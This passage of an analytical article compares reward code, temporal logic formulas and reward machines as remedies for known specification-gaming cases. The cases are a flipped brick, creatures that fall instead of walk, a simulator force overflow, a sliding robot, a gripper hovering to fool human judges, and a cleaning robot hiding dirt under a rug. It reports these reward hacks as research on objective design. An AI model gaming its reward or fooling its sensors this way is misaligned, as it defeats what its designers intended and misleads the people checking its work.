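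A robustness score would change the exploit in a different way. One reader of DeepMind's article asked why the arm hadn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face further. Krakovna replied that height above 3 cm earned no more reward, and that flipping was the easiest way to collect it. But the robustness score of F(bottom_z > 0.03) is the greatest height the bottom face reaches, minus 0.03. A brick held 20 cm up scores 0.17, far more than a flipped brick on the table, so the best policy is to lift it properly. Training might still get stuck on flipping because it is much easier to discover.

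To correct the test itself, Krakovna's article suggests also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face. In code this is

```python
if bottom_z > 0.03 and top_z > bottom_z:
```

and in the formula it is bottom_z > 0.03 ∧ top_z > bottom_z. The designer has to notice that bricks can be upside down, and once that happens, the correction takes a few characters in any form.

### The falling creatures

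Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average ground speed over ten seconds, and some evolved to be tall and fall over. Suppose a designer replaces the score with a formula that requires at least 2 m of travel:

F[0,10](distance > 2)

If a formal specification only requires a creature to travel 2 m, a tall enough creature can satisfy it by falling. The creature can trigger a reward machine's event "has travelled 2 m" in the same way. The failure survives the change of form because neither form adds the requirement that the designer left out.

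Formulas have more to offer once the designer has noticed the problem. A second condition can require the creature's body to stay above half its starting height h₀ throughout:

F[0,10](distance > 2) ∧ G[0,10](height > 0.5 h₀)

A formula can require that a creature never fall, so that no amount of distance makes up for a fall. Reward code often expresses such a requirement as a penalty, which an agent can trade against other terms. If the code gives 1 point per metre and deducts 1 for falling, a creature that falls after 4 m scores 3 and beats one that walks 2 m without falling. Only the walking creature satisfies the formula. This advantage holds when training maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, but averaging robustness scores over many runs can bring the trade-offs back.

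Toro Icarte and colleagues build a rule of this kind into a reward machine for an office robot. The machine gives a reward of 1 only if the robot delivers coffee without breaking any decorations. The notation may encourage designers to write strict rules, but they can also write them in code, for example with a variable that cancels all rewards after a breakage.

Strict rules also have drawbacks. Once the robot has broken one decoration, it can no longer earn the reward, so it has no reason to avoid breaking the others. A penalty for each breakage would still discourage further damage. A robot that breaks something in nearly every early episode would also receive almost no reward to learn from.

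Sims fixed the failure by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed, without changing the scoring function. An auditor who examined only the objective, in any notation, would have missed both the cause of the failure and the fix.

### The carrier brake and the sliding robot

Robert Feldt's evolved brake controllers scored well for low stress by applying forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero. A formal version of the objective might be

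F stopped ∧ G(force < limit)

where "force" is the number that the simulator reports. A recorded force of zero satisfies the second condition, and with the largest possible margin. A reward machine that moves to a failure state when the force exceeds the limit would never make that move. The bug therefore passes unchanged into both formal versions.

A model checker could find the fault if its model included the overflow and the true force, but an engineer who knew to include the overflow would probably have fixed the simulator already. A simpler approach is to check that the recorded force is never zero while the aircraft is braking hard, and a programmer can add that check to any of the three forms.

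DeepMind describes another simulator bug, in which a robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Here a formula can at least rule out the symptom:

G(F[0,1] left foot up) ∧ G(F[0,1] right foot up)

To discourage a robot from sliding instead of stepping, a designer can require each foot to leave the ground at least once in every second. Signal temporal logic expresses such timing rules compactly, while code would need a timer for each foot. But the designer has to see the robot slide before knowing to add the rule, and the agent might then learn to twitch its feet while it slides.

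### The hovering gripper

The gripper that hovered in front of its object earned its reward from a model trained on people's judgements. A designer could instead use those judgements to define the proposition "grasped", then write the formula F grasped or a reward machine that rewards the same event. If the judgement still comes from the same camera image, the hovering gripper satisfies the formula and earns the machine's reward.

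Requiring events to happen in a set order can protect a reward machine from some false labels. Parac, Ardon and colleagues give the example of a drawer that a robot must unlock before opening. If the image model wrongly reports an open drawer before the machine has registered the unlocking, the machine doesn't move to the finished state. For the gripper, a designer could have the machine accept "grasped" only after the joint sensors report closed fingers.

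This works because the extra label comes from a different sensor, which the camera trick doesn't affect. If a single misleading image makes every label true in the right order, the ordering rule adds no protection. Code could also require, in one line, that the two sensors agree.

A small experiment with reward code shows what a separate rule can do when a sensor is fooled. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a robot to remove four pieces of dirt from a grid. The robot's reward came from a sensor that couldn't distinguish a clean square from one with dirt under a rug. Osei also trained a version with a separate rule that penalized the robot for covering dirt or still carrying it when the episode ended. The table describes one final run of each version.

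| | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt covered with a rug | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt put in the bin | 0 | 2 of 4 |

The penalty was 2 for each covered piece, while the sensor reward rose by 1, so covering dirt now lowered the total reward. Osei also proves that the total gain in sensor reward equals the amount of dirt in the bin plus the number of penalised events. In this grid, the penalty therefore exactly measures the gap between the sensor reward and the true objective.

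However, the penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Those demonstrations were evidently important for learning to clean, because when an earlier version accidentally overwrote them during training, the agent's true performance fell back towards the original agent's. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. Osei lists the two agents' total gains as 2 and 3, even though both started from the same grid and ended with the same sensor score.

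The penalty also required knowing the exploit in advance and detecting it without the sensor. A designer could write "never cover dirt" as the formula G ¬cover, but would need the same knowledge.

### A fault that the formal version adds

A formal specification could even make matters worse if its tidy appearance led people to trust it too much. GPT-4o's machine for the UnlockToUnlock puzzle has a plausible example. The agent has to open two locked doors, and a ball in the last room appears to be the final target. These are the machine's last two transitions:

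| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u4 | `entered_goal_room` | u5 (finished) | +0.3 |
| u4 | `got_ball` | u5 (finished) | +1 |

If the ball is in the goal room, the agent will nearly always enter the room before picking up the ball. The machine then gives 0.3 and finishes, so the agent never receives the reward of 1. An agent trained on this machine alone would have no reason to touch the ball.

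Creus Castanyer and colleagues added the machine's rewards to those of the environment, which presumably still rewarded the real goal, and their agents learned the task. But if someone treated the machine as the complete specification, its success condition would be wrong. Each row looks sensible by itself, and the fault appears only when a reader follows the events in order. Software could easily find it if someone specified that entering the room comes first.

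No study has measured whether people trust a state machine more than equivalent code, so the danger of false confidence is still conjecture. There is better evidence that faults move into the labels. In experiments by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, bad image labels alone sharply reduced success on one task.

### Verdicts by fault class

| Incident | Reward code | Temporal logic formula | Reward machine |
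|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable reward: circling boat | Occurs when every hit earns points (observed); disappears if only finishing does (derived) | Disappears under "eventually finish"; persists under "hit targets forever" (derived) | Disappears if only finishing earns a reward; returns if hits earn rewards on a loop (derived) |
| Wrong success condition: flipped brick | Occurs with the faulty height test (observed) | Flipping alone fails the full stacking formula (derived), but the agent probably learns too little to stack (conjectured) | Persists, but earns 0.25 once instead of up to 37.5 (derived) |
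| Missing requirement: falling creatures | Occurs when only speed counts (observed) | Persists until the designer adds the requirement (derived), which may be easier as a strict rule (conjectured) | Persists until the designer adds a failure state (derived) |
| Simulator bug: carrier brake | Occurs when the recorded force is wrong (observed) | Persists, because the formula uses the same number (derived) | Persists, because the failure event never occurs (derived) |
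| Fooled judge: hovering gripper | Occurred with a reward learned from people's judgements (observed); persists in code that uses them (derived) | Persists if "grasped" comes from the same image (derived) | Persists with the same image; a required event from another sensor can block it (derived) |
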